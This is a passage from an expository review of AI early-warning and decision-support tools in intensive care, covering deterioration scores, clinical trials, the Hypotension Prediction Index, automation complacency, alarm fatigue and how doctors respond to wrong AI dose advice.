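| 14:00 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 30 breaths a minute; still 50% oxygen |
| 15:15 | 2.3 | 1.5 | Handover; 45% oxygen |

At 07:00 the nurse asks how the child looked overnight and when the last blood tests were taken. She examines him herself to have a baseline for later findings.

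The cardiovascular score triples in one step at 08:15. The child is asking for breakfast, his hands are warm and the cuff pressure is the same as at seven. The nurse finds that a colleague lowered the bed without moving the sensor, and she moves it at 08:25. The score is above 4, so the rule still requires her to call the doctor. She explains what she found, and the doctor comes and agrees. They don't give fluid and plan to check the score again at 09:15, when the software will have had half an hour of correct pressures.

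The false peak of 4.3 at 08:15 could also hide a real rise later. If the cardiovascular score has risen to 3.5 by 11:15, anyone who compares it with the value three hours earlier will think it has fallen. The nurse writes "sensor error" beside the 08:15 value so that nobody uses it as a baseline.

At 10:45 the respiratory score has risen by only 1.2 in three hours, so the rule doesn't yet require a call. But the nurse sees that the child is working harder to breathe and needs more oxygen than earlier, so she calls the doctor. The doctor hears little air entering the base of the left lung and orders an X-ray and blood tests. When the score meets the rule an hour later, the X-ray is already done. Staff must call when the score meets the rule, but they can also call earlier.

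By 11:45 the cardiovascular score has risen too. The new white cell count is well above the one from 05:00, and the doctor suspects a chest infection. She has already considered the count, so she does not treat the higher score as further evidence. She starts antibiotics, chest physiotherapy and high-flow oxygen, which delivers warmed gas through the nose at a high rate. The nurse records: "Resp. score 3.4, was 1.3 at 09:15. Flaring, little air entry left base, partial collapse on X-ray. High-flow from 12:00. Review 13:00. Call consultant if he needs over 60% oxygen or tires."

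At 13:00 little has changed, but he isn't tiring, so they continue and set the next review for 14:00. By then the respiratory score has halved, and a resident asks whether the child could leave the unit that evening. The nurse points out that he still needs 50% oxygen, which the software doesn't take into account. They lower the oxygen in small steps and watch his breathing, which shows more about his recovery than the score does. At 15:15 the nurse hands over the respiratory score of 1.5 along with the oxygen setting, the peak score of 3.4 and the time of the next review, because the current score alone would suggest that he is in the same condition as at 07:00.

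### Passive displays and required responses

The Virginia rule requires staff to act when a score crosses a limit. A hospital can instead show the scores and let staff judge how to respond. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with CoMET over 10,422 visits to adult heart wards, outside intensive care.

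According to the *PM-IMPACCT* protocol, the wards had 85 beds in 56 rooms. Every two months, the researchers randomly chose again which groups of rooms would display scores. Staff were taught about the display, and research coordinators brought it up on ward rounds. If a score rose by 2 within three hours, an optional guideline suggested that the nurse assess the patient and consider calling a doctor or nurse practitioner. The researchers expected a nurse to see such a rise about once every three shifts.

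The display did not change the primary outcome, the number of hours free from clinical deterioration in the 21 days after admission. Poor prediction doesn't seem to fully explain this. *AI tool shows promise in predicting deteriorating patient condition*, from AONL, a US association of nurse leaders, reports that the tool predicted deterioration accurately in a separate analysis of more than 10,400 visits, particularly from respiratory causes. An earlier model from the same university was only moderately good at ranking patients by their risk of deterioration, with an AUROC of about 0.72 for both cardiology and heart surgery patients in *Cardiorespiratory dynamics measured from continuous ECG monitoring improves detection of deterioration*.

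The design could also have hidden a benefit. Anyone in the corridor could see which beds had scores, and staff who learned from the display could apply what they learned to patients without scores. The protocol projected that 11% of participants would be lost from the main analysis because their room would switch groups or they would move to another room. Patients who went home without an event counted as having all 504 hours free of deterioration, so most patients could not have had a better result. An emergency transfer to intensive care also counted as deterioration, so if a nurse noticed a rising score and got her patient transferred six hours sooner, the trial recorded six fewer hours free of deterioration.

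In the paediatric intensive care study by Spaeder and colleagues, the rule did require an examination. They compared the 18 months before the display with 18 months after it, leaving out three months in between. The unit had 26 cardiac arrests in 8,658 patient-days before and 25 in 10,409 afterwards, a fall from 3.0 to 2.4 per 1,000 patient-days. At the old rate, the second period would have had about 31 arrests, about six more than occurred. Chance could easily explain the difference, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates were 2.0 to 4.4 before and 1.6 to 3.5 after.

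One result was statistically significant. Arrests in which the child's own circulation did not return fell from 1.4 to 0.4 per 1,000 patient-days, or from about 12 arrests to about 4. Spaeder and colleagues suggest that warned staff may have prepared better for dangerous procedures such as intubation. That is plausible, but the share of children who died in the unit after an arrest did not differ between the periods. The researchers also did not adjust for the children's age or type of illness, and could not measure how often staff followed the rule.

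These two studies don't establish that required responses work and passive displays don't. The ward trial followed adults, compared patients treated at the same time and counted hours without deterioration, while the paediatric study followed children already in intensive care, compared them with earlier patients and counted arrests. Other improvements in care between 2021 and 2024 could have produced the paediatric study's result, a problem the ward trial's random allocation protects against. Even if both effects were real, nobody could tell how much of the difference between them came from the rule requiring a response.

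The CONCERN trial is the strongest evidence that a passive display can help. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, a preprint by Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), describes its design. The researchers randomized 74 units, including 21 ICUs, in four US hospitals to show the score or not. The score appeared as a green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly, on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. The icon made no sound and opened no message, and the hospitals did not change their rules for calling for help.

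The final paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Mortality was 0.55% in the units with the icon and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. In a physician's summary of the trial, Liu expresses the same effect as a 35.6% lower instantaneous risk of death. In the preprint, patients in the units with the icon also had shorter average stays (6.6 days instead of 7.2) and were about 25% more likely to be transferred unexpectedly to intensive care.

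Rossetti and colleagues stopped following each patient at the first recorded event, so the preprint's counts of 181 deaths with the icon and 265 with usual care exclude patients who died after sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unexpected transfer. Extra transfers in the icon group could therefore have lowered its death count. A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the result. At the usual-care rates, the icon group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers, but it had 181 and 505. Even if all 58 extra transferred patients had later died, more than half of the 133-death difference would remain.

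However, the benefit may not carry over to intensive care. The main results combine ICUs with wards, and ICU nurses already watch closely and chart often, so extra charting may stand out less. On a ward, a doctor could learn from the icon about a worry that would otherwise stay in the nurse's notes. CoMET mostly combines measurements that a doctor can see on the monitor, which may partly explain why the two ward results differ.

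The PM-IMPACCT protocol also cites an earlier trial in newborn care. Researchers displayed a risk score based on heart rate patterns for half of more than 3,000 infants of very low birth weight, and mortality fell by 20%. But that score was for infants prone to sepsis, and adult ICU patients are at risk of many different events.

Ward studies of organized responses are also inconclusive. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, software sent alerts directly to a rapid response team for some of 571 patients and hid them for the others. Transfers to intensive care were nearly the same, at 17.8% and 18.2%. By contrast, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) found a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care or cardiac arrests among 9,938 patients.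 It compared patients just above the score that triggers a response with patients just below it (a regression discontinuity design). That study counted fewer transfers as a success, but the CONCERN trial found more transfers alongside fewer deaths.

Hospitals can also use available staff time, instead of a score threshold, to set how many patients get a required response. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a team of intensive care physicians that visits the 15 ward patients with the highest scores every day. The team's workload stays the same when scores drift upwards, but the patient ranked sixteenth gets no visit, however high the score.

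### The Hypotension Prediction Index

The Hypotension Prediction Index, made by the US company Edwards Lifesciences, gives much less advance warning. It analyses the shape of the arterial pressure wave and shows a number from 0 to 100. A high number is a warning that mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat, will soon fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Most of the trials took place in operating theatres, where an anaesthetist is at the patient's side.

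In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, 99 patients having surgery other than heart surgery were split into two groups. Clinicians treated one group when the index reached 85 and gave the other standard care. The researchers measured how far and for how long blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg, averaged over the operation. The median was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg without it. In a 200-minute operation, 0.50 corresponds to ten minutes at a pressure of 55, and 0.16 to about three. But the index group also spent more time with high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, a drug that narrows blood vessels, so some of that treatment may have been unnecessary.

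Other trials had conflicting results. The *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management* reports that a small trial found less hypotension with the index and a larger one did not, and calls the clinical benefit uncertain. Even if the index improves blood pressure, patients may not benefit. *Year in Review 2025* describes Habicher and colleagues' trial of 150 patients having lung surgery. The index group had fewer and shorter episodes of low pressure, but 5 of 75 patients with the index had kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 without it. The trial was far too small to detect a moderate effect on the kidneys in either direction. Edwards funded at least four of the studies listed in *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications*, though the 99-patient trial had no outside funding.

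The required response to an alert also varied. In Habicher's trial, an index of 70 started a fixed sequence of brief checks for a cause, each linked to a treatment. Clinicians gave fluid if the amount of blood pumped per beat varied enough to suggest it would help, then dobutamine, which strengthens the heartbeat, if the heart was pumping too little, and a drug to narrow the vessels if pressure was low despite adequate flow. *Hypotension Prediction Index software for management of hypotension* is the protocol for a 213-patient trial comparing patients whose clinicians could see the index with patients whose clinicians could not. This comparison tests the prediction and the response together, so a finding of no benefit could mean that the index is poor, the warning comes too late, or clinicians left alerts untreated. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to record how many alerts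 led to treatment, and how quickly.

*Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients* tested the index's accuracy in 41 intensive care patients with COVID-19, but not whether using it helped them. At a threshold of 90, the index had a sensitivity of 91%, a specificity of 87% and a positive predictive value of 69%. The median warning time was just under four minutes, which is enough for a nurse to check the sensor, look at the patient and adjust an infusion, but not to wait for a blood test. *Incidence, Severity and Clinical Factors Associated with Hypotension* (2022) found that three quarters of patients in a mixed ICU had at least one episode of low blood pressure, and left open whether using predictive models to prevent these episodes would improve outcomes.

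Critics argue that the index mostly repeats the current pressure. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* reports that in 100 surgical patients the rank correlation between the index and the pressure at the same moment was 0.99, where 1 would mean a perfect match. The review attributes this to the developers' using information about the outcome to select training examples. Suppose every example without later hypotension came from a time when pressure was comfortably high. The training data would then contain no cases in which a pressure of 70 stayed at 70, and the model would learn that a pressure of 70 predicts hypotension. Tests that select examples in the same way would overstate the model's accuracy.

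Neither the index's accuracy, which its defenders point to, nor its trial results answer the criticism. The meta-analysis *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods* calls its predictive ability excellent, but current blood pressure is a good predictor of pressure in five minutes, so an index that copied it would also score well. The meta-analysis also cites a review of five randomized trials with 461 patients in which measures of hypotension improved. An alert that goes off at a pressure of 72 might lead to earlier treatment and less hypotension, but an ordinary alarm set at 72 might do the same for less money.

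A direct comparison with such an alarm would be more informative. In *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) set out to compare the index with plain pressure thresholds on the time from alert to event, the positive predictive value and the share of episodes missed. An ICU considering the index could make the same comparison on its own recordings before buying it. Until then, a nurse who has just read a pressure of 68 off the monitor should treat a high index as largely repeating that information.

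### Clinicians compared with models

A prediction helps staff more when they would have missed the event without it. Burger, Pasquier and colleagues, in *A study on intensive care early event prediction* (2025), compared intensive care clinicians with published models at predicting imminent circulatory and respiratory failure. They report "notable gains" for the models over the clinicians and suggest that the models could complement clinical judgement. They describe the results as early, and their abstract gives no figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

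The result of such a comparison depends heavily on what the clinicians can see and what counts as an event. A doctor who predicts from a chart can't see mottled skin or hear a nurse's worry, and will do worse than the same doctor at the bedside. A doctor who expects circulatory failure may also start treatment and prevent it, which makes a correct prediction look wrong. In a fair test, researchers would ask the staff caring for the patient for their estimate, record what they treated after answering, and check whether combining their estimate with the model's predicts better than either one alone.

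## How complacency arises at the bedside

Complacency can begin with a nurse who is doing her job well. Suppose she has two patients and examines both every hour. One starts to bleed and needs blood, new infusions and a scan. The other's risk scores have been low since yesterday, so she puts off his ten o'clock examination until eleven, and he is fine. Over the next weeks she does the same with other low-scoring patients, and nearly all of them are fine too. After a few months she examines such patients every three hours and couldn't say when she decided to. Then the software misses a deterioration, and nobody examines the patient until he is very ill.

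She had little chance to learn from experience that the longer interval was risky. In the example of 1,000 patient-shifts, 6 had an event without an alert. A nurse who works 15 shifts a month with two patients per shift would have such an event about once every five or six months, and she might have gone home before anyone noticed it. About 26 of her 30 patient-shifts each month pass without an alert, and almost every check during them finds nothing. When she skips a check, she spends the time on a patient who visibly needs it, so she sees the benefit immediately.

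Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness" and conclude that experts are no better protected from it than beginners. People also learn this carelessness without any software. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015. A track team had walked back from its work site in the morning without incident while trains were running. After lunch, the team assumed it could safely do so again.

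### The experiment of 1993

The best-known demonstration of complacency comes from aviation research. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that tested 40 people with a flight simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first of these experiments.

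Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two tanks at a set level, and supervised software that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer shifted from its normal position. When the software detected the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. When the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault disappeared. The researchers told all participants that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

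For one group, the software caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, 14 of 16 for half of the participants and 9 of 16 for the rest. For the second group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Both groups therefore had, on average, the same number of faults to find that the software had missed.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later block, the group with constant reliability found significantly fewer of the faults that the software had missed. The group with changing reliability was finding more than 80% of them after the fourth block. Later reviews usually quote averages of 82% with changing reliability and 33% with constant reliability.

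Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that each similar encounter strengthens the view. Software that keeps changing would prevent the view from setting. (This is also one argument for exposing trainees to failures.)

More surprisingly, participants whose software missed 7 of 16 faults did no better than those whose software missed 2. They may not have known how often their software missed faults. The simulation confirmed each fault a participant caught, but a fault that nobody caught disappeared while the "OK" light stayed green. An intensive care nurse gets similarly poor feedback if a patient deteriorates unnoticed on her shift and a colleague discovers it on the next one.

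For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the monitoring software off. The constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group, although both had performed similarly in manual practice.

The effect occurred only when participants had other work to do. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave them only the gauges to supervise, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. This makes it unlikely that people in the multitask experiment missed failures because they could not see them or did not understand the job. A nurse who spots every error on a screen in a quiet classroom may therefore still miss errors when two pumps are alarming and a relative is asking questions.

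Another experiment in the 1992 report shows why people move their attention away from automated work. Automating one of the three tasks helped participants do some of the others better, although the benefit shrank with practice. Participants later reported noticing 50% of the small irregularities in the automated task when it was tracking, 40% when it was gauge monitoring and 25% when it was fuel management. These figures are rough because they depend on memory, but they are consistent with people shifting attention from the automated task to the others and doing better on them as a result.

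The 33% from the simulation can't be used to estimate how many deteriorations nurses miss, because intensive care differs from the simulation in important ways. Even the better software in the simulation missed a fault every five minutes on average, whereas the nurse in the example meets a missed event a few times a year. Simulator research with highly reliable systems suggests that when failures are rarer, people trust the system more and catch a smaller share of them. On the other hand, a nurse also goes to the bedside to give drugs, turn the patient and empty drains, and may notice a problem that she wasn't looking for. A deteriorating patient also doesn't return to normal after ten seconds, as the simulated faults did, so a later check can still find the problem. The experiment does show that adults who know a system is imperfect, and have been told to watch it, can still watch it badly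 when they have other work.

### What a check costs

Clinicians have a strong incentive to skip checks, as the 1,000 patient-shifts show. Suppose a check takes five minutes and never misses an event.

| Patient-shifts checked | Staff time | Events found | Time per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 with an alert | 10 hours | 24 | 25 minutes |
| 879 without an alert | 73 hours | 6 | 12 hours |

A nurse with five free minutes will therefore find far more events by going to a patient with an alert, so she should usually go there first if she has to choose. But the 73 hours are spread across the whole staff of a 20-bed unit over about 17 days. A nurse with two patients would spend about nine minutes a shift on one extra check of each patient without an alert. Most units would probably consider that worthwhile to find six more deteriorating patients.

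One check per shift won't catch an event that begins an hour later. With eight checks a shift, the time required rises to about 70 minutes per nurse and 98 hours per event found, so it matters a great deal which patients she checks. A patient whose risk a doctor put at 30% before looking at the software still has a risk of about 9% if there is no alert. Among patients like him, five-minute checks find roughly one event per hour of work. A nurse who spreads her checks evenly over all patients without an alert wastes most of them, but if she stops checking these patients altogether, she also misses the events that would have taken little time to find.

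### When checking less is sensible

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". Anyone with several tasks has to look away from each of them some of the time, and will miss some failures even with the best possible division of attention. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers need to work out how often the person should have looked and show that she looked less often. Aerossurance quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

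This objection applies to the 1993 experiment. Before the main sessions, the researchers told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because software would handle the gauges. A participant who looked at the gauges only occasionally was arguably following instructions.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies the missing standard for a similar simulation. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This may be because each fault lasted only a few seconds, so catching one required looking about equally often whether faults were common or rare. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had incurred higher monitoring penalties than others, as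 would be expected if they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which the researchers consider inconsistent with complacency because complacency should have made it worse.

Parasuraman and Manzey kept the concept in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They accept part of the objection, because they apply the term to monitoring that falls below some standard or optimal level and visibly harms performance. They attribute the shortfall to how people divide attention between competing tasks, which makes it less of a character flaw. They report that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it.

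The 1992 results give their side some further support. The group with changing reliability caught far more faults without doing significantly worse at the other tasks. If the constant-reliability group could have done the same, it missed faults for no measurable benefit, which is hard to call a sensible allocation. But with only 24 participants, the study could have failed to detect a small drop in performance on the other tasks.

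For a unit, the useful part of this dispute is the demand for a standard. A simple calculation shows what one depends on. Suppose a check takes *c* minutes, events that the software misses begin at a rate of *r* per patient-hour, and the unit would spend *h* minutes of staff time to spare a patient one hour of unnoticed deterioration. With a check every *T* hours, checking costs *c* ÷ *T* minutes per hour. An event goes unnoticed for *T* ÷ 2 hours on average, which costs *r* × *h* × *T* ÷ 2. The total is lowest when

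*T* = √(2*c* ÷ (*r* × *h*))

If a check takes five minutes and the unit would give ten hours of staff time to avoid an hour's delay, the best interval between checks is about 4.4 hours for the average patient without an alert. That patient's risk is 0.7% per eight-hour shift, or one event in about 1,170 hours. For a patient with a 9% risk per shift, the best interval is about 1.2 hours.

These intervals are not a guide to practice, because the 600-minute figure is invented and harm may not grow evenly with delay. A patient can be safe for two hours and die in the next ten minutes. The square root in the formula is more useful. If new software missed only a quarter as many events, the best interval would double, so even a large improvement would justify somewhat fewer checks, but never none. The formula also implies that clinicians can check too often. A nurse who examines a stable patient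 every ten minutes because she distrusts all software may be neglecting another patient.

Nurses who examine patients without active alerts less often than they did last year may or may not have become complacent. If they now spend that time with sicker patients and still meet the unit's minimum for examinations, the software may be working as the hospital intended. But if they also skip patients who looked ill at handover, low scores have started to replace their own judgement.

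### Responding to alerts and relying on silence

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on a warning system. *Compliance* means acting when it gives a warning, and *reliance*, in his narrower use of the word, means holding off when it gives none. Trust questionnaires often mix the two, but a nurse can do a lot of one and little of the other.

In principle, false alarms reduce compliance, because people learn that a warning often means nothing and respond more slowly or less often. Missed events reduce reliance, because people learn that silence is unsafe and check more for themselves. In practice, these effects overlap. When Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared the two in a laboratory task, misses mainly reduced reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People seem to lose trust in an aid altogether when it keeps giving false alarms.

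Despite that result, a unit with many false alerts may not be safe from complacency. In the 1,000 patient-shifts, there were 97 false alerts and 6 missed events, so a nurse would meet about 16 false alerts for every missed event. She would recognise a false alert within minutes, but she might never connect a late diagnosis with a missing alert. She would therefore quickly become inclined to ignore alerts, but only slowly learn not to rely on their absence.

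Limongi assigns the two errors to different nurses, but one nurse could easily make both in a single shift. If she dismisses an alert on one patient at midnight and skips another patient's examination at one because his score is low, an average of her behaviour would look like moderate trust. A course leader who tells her to trust the software less may correct the second error and worsen the first. She needs two separate lessons, one on what an alert adds and one on what silence leaves open. (Following a wrong treatment suggestion is a different problem again, because the nurse or doctor then has a proposal to examine.)

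Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but increases missed events. Suppose the unit raises it so that sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% and specificity rises from 90% to 95%. Alerts drop from 121 to about 67, which staff will notice and welcome. Missed events double from 6 to 12, but when there is no alert, there is still no event about 98.7% of the time, compared with 99.3% before. Nurses who go by experience will hardly notice this small change. They will also have less reason to check patients, even though they should check more because the system misses more events.

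### Alarm fatigue

Counts of ICU alarms vary widely with what researchers include. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded all bedside monitor alarms in five adult ICUs with 77 beds in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, but most appeared only on a screen or in the monitor's log. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, so a nurse with one patient would hear about 66 in an 8.5-hour shift, or one every eight minutes. The researchers checked heart rhythm alarms by hand and found that 89% of those were false. Counts that include alarms from devices generally are more than four times as high, at roughly 820 per patient per day.

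Each day, a 20-bed unit with seven prediction alerts would therefore also have at least 3,700 audible monitor alarms. The prediction alerts add almost nothing to the noise, but making them more precise will not by itself undo habits that clinicians have learned from the monitor alarms.

False alarms can slow nurses' responses in at least three ways. Nurses may get so used to a sound that they no longer notice it. They may notice it and reasonably judge that it is probably false. Or they may want to respond but be unable to, because the next alarm comes before they have finished dealing with the last. A unit needs to know which of these problems it has, since a new sound might help with the first, fewer false alarms with the second and more staff with the third. The evidence on software warnings is similar to that on monitors. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong,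 Han and colleagues, 2025) links frequent alerts with low specificity to alert fatigue and low trust, and notes that prescribers override many medication warnings.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a US children's hospital to measure how quickly they responded to monitor alarms. In the paediatric ICU, 87% of alarms needed no action, as did 99% on a general ward. The more of these unnecessary alarms there had been in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next alarm. Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but the study could not prove it was the cause, because nurses whose patients set off many alarms may just have been busier.

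In 2017 the same group published a larger video study from a children's ward, outside intensive care. Nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond to an alarm, but only about one minute if it signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm. They responded about twice as fast if one of the child's earlier alarms had required treatment. Nurses with less than a year of experience were also about twice as fast as the others.

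The nurses seem to have been sorting alarms more than becoming desensitized to them. They used the type of alarm and the child's history to decide which could wait, and a ten-minute delay may have been harmless when fewer than 1% of alarms needed action. Moray and Inagaki's point applies here too, since a slow response shows fatigue only if somebody has worked out how fast it should have been. But new nurses responded faster, which suggests that the sorting is partly a learned habit, and a habit formed on monitor alarms may not suit prediction alerts, of which one in five is true.

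### Silence as reassurance

Nurses may examine a patient less because they are busy elsewhere, or because they take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well. Karraz and Shahin's idea of "AI Omission Trust" is based on the second possibility. They expect the problem to grow as people come to believe that the software catches everything, since they will then find the absence of an alert more reassuring. They also expect time pressure to make it worse, because tired staff can treat a low score as a reason to stop looking.

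Karraz and Shahin's most practical claim is that measures against automation bias will not help when the software is silent. One such measure makes clinicians commit to their own judgement before they see the software's advice. The two argue that this cannot work when there is no advice, because there is no moment at which to step in. Their example is a radiology department whose software detects 95% of lung nodules. Radiologists there must record their own reading before they see what the software has flagged, but not when it has flagged nothing.

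The example doesn't quite work. If radiologists had to write their reading first only for flagged images, they would know from the requirement that the software had found something. To avoid this, the department would have to require it for every image, including those the software hadn't flagged. An ICU could likewise have nurses examine each patient and record a judgement at fixed times before opening the display. That takes time, as the 73 hours show, but it creates the moment that Karraz and Shahin consider missing. Their argument is stronger for interruptive alerts, where nothing prompts a nurse to think about the software until a message appears.

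Karraz and Shahin say that they have not measured this reassurance, and that nobody has yet shown that it can be separated from automation bias, alert fatigue or poorly calibrated trust in general. The 1993 experiment came close to measuring it, since its "OK" light stayed green while the software was missing a fault. But the experiment recorded only whether participants pressed a key, so it could not distinguish someone who never looked at the gauge from someone who looked, saw the green light and felt reassured.

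In a direct test, researchers would ask clinicians to estimate a patient's risk, tell half of them that the software is running and has given no alert, tell the others that it is offline, and ask all of them again. For the patient at 30%, the correct second estimate from clinicians told there was no alert is about 9%, provided that the software's evidence is independent of theirs. Clinicians who said 1% would be reading far too much into the lack of an alert, and the researchers could check whether they also waited longer before examining the patient.

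## What clinicians do when the advice is wrong

A wrong suggestion is easier to study than a missing alert, because a researcher can ask a doctor for a dose, show her the software's dose and ask again. The results of these experiments seem to conflict. Intensive care doctors in a simulated ward stopped most of the dangerous suggestions, but radiologists reading breast X-rays usually agreed with wrong ones. Anyone who trains ICU staff needs to know when they are likely to accept wrong advice rather than reject it.

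### Measuring how far advice moves a dose

Suppose a doctor plans to give noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The software suggests 0.30, and she settles on 0.15. The influence of the advice is

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (advised dose − initial dose)

which here is 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25. She has moved a quarter of the way towards the software's dose. An influence of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 1 means that she adopted it completely, and a negative value means that she moved away from it. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, took this measure from earlier work by Yaniv and colleagues.

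The measure is undefined when the doctor's first dose equals the advised one, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. If she starts at 0.28, sees advice of 0.30 and ends at 0.24, the influence is −2, although she has changed the dose by only 0.04. Averages can also mislead. Four doctors who each move a quarter of the way towards the advice have the same average as one who adopts it completely and three who ignore it, but if the advice is dangerous, the doctor who adopts it puts a patient at serious risk.

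The measure also doesn't show whether a doctor gave the advice too much weight. If her errors and the software's are equally large and unrelated, she does best on average by moving halfway towards its suggestion, an influence of 0.5, because their errors partly cancel out. If the software's errors are typically twice as large as hers, the best influence is 0.2. If she can see that a suggested dose is dangerous, the best influence is 0. A doctor who uses advice well is therefore influenced much more by good suggestions than by bad ones.

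### Thirty-eight doctors in a simulated ward

Festor and colleagues tested 38 intensive care doctors at a simulation centre in London. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 decisions. For each patient, the doctor could examine a mannequin, read a paper chart, a handover note and a live monitor, and question a nurse, played by a researcher who gave only standard answers. The doctor then chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour and said whether they wanted a senior opinion. After that, a screen showed the AI's recommendation. The doctor chose doses again and said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

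The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, without real prediction software. Each doctor received four safe and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were for far too much or far too little of one or both drugs. One was to sharply raise the drug dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations, so about 13 would have gone ahead. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's rejection rate of 92% includes cases where doctors didn't stop an unsafe recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. Counting these as rejections assumes that a senior colleague is available and would refuse the treatment. It may also count some general caution as a reaction to the advice, since doctors wanted a senior opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation, compared with 57% after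 seeing an unsafe one.

Doctors with less than five years in intensive care asked for a second opinion more often than doctors with more experience (70% compared with 28%). When the researchers counted a request as catching an unsafe recommendation, the two groups caught similar shares. A unit whose junior doctors use such software at night would lose part of this protection if they could not reach a senior doctor.

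Stopping 29% of the safe suggestions is not necessarily under-reliance, because a safe suggestion may not be the best one, and the doctors' own first doses for the same patient varied widely. But that rate would matter in practice, where unsafe suggestions should be much rarer than one in three. If software made 1,000 suggestions, 20 of them unsafe, and doctors responded as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 17 unsafe suggestions and 284 safe ones. Only about 6% of the stopped suggestions would be unsafe, and three unsafe ones would still go ahead.

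Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors, recorded where they looked. After an unsafe recommendation they looked at the software's screen 37% more often than after a safe one. They did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor, the patient or the on-screen explanations. They had studied the patient's data a few minutes earlier and may have remembered it. Still, they probably rejected these doses because the numbers looked wrong, without going back to find out why. This works for extreme doses, but less well when the software suggests an unusual dose because of a laboratory result the doctor has overlooked, since she can't tell whether the dose is correct without returning to the chart.

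A doctor can also stop a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Doctors changed at least one of their doses in 46% of cases after seeing the recommendation, and the influence measure did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The same influence shifts a dose more when the advice is further from the doctor's initial dose. An influence of 0.25 moves a dose of 0.10 to 0.15 if the advice is 0.30, but to 0.30 if the advice is 0.90. On average, noradrenaline doses shifted by 0.08 after unsafe recommendations and by 0.01 after safe ones, although fluid doses shifted more after safe ones. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for help, which reduces the danger somewhat.

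In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse, a researcher following a script, then tried three times to change the doctor's decision. This failed 95% of the time, but two junior doctors agreed to an unsafe treatment they had first stopped. A trusted colleague might well be more persuasive, whether right or wrong.

Doctors would probably stop fewer unsafe suggestions on a real unit. Festor and colleagues warn that the extreme doses in their study may have inflated the share that doctors stopped. The doctors in the study had no time pressure and no other patients waiting. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the software prospectively (on new patients as they were being treated), which gave them a reason to be suspicious. They had to prescribe exact hourly doses, whereas intensive care doctors usually set a target blood pressure and let the nurse adjust the drug to reach it.

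### Partial agreement

Clinicians often accept part of a suggestion. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud on video calls while they made treatment decisions for four patients from real hospital records. They decided on the first patient unaided. For the other three, software recommended doses of fluid and of vasopressors such as noradrenaline. The researchers chose cases in which the recommendation differed from what clinicians usually did.

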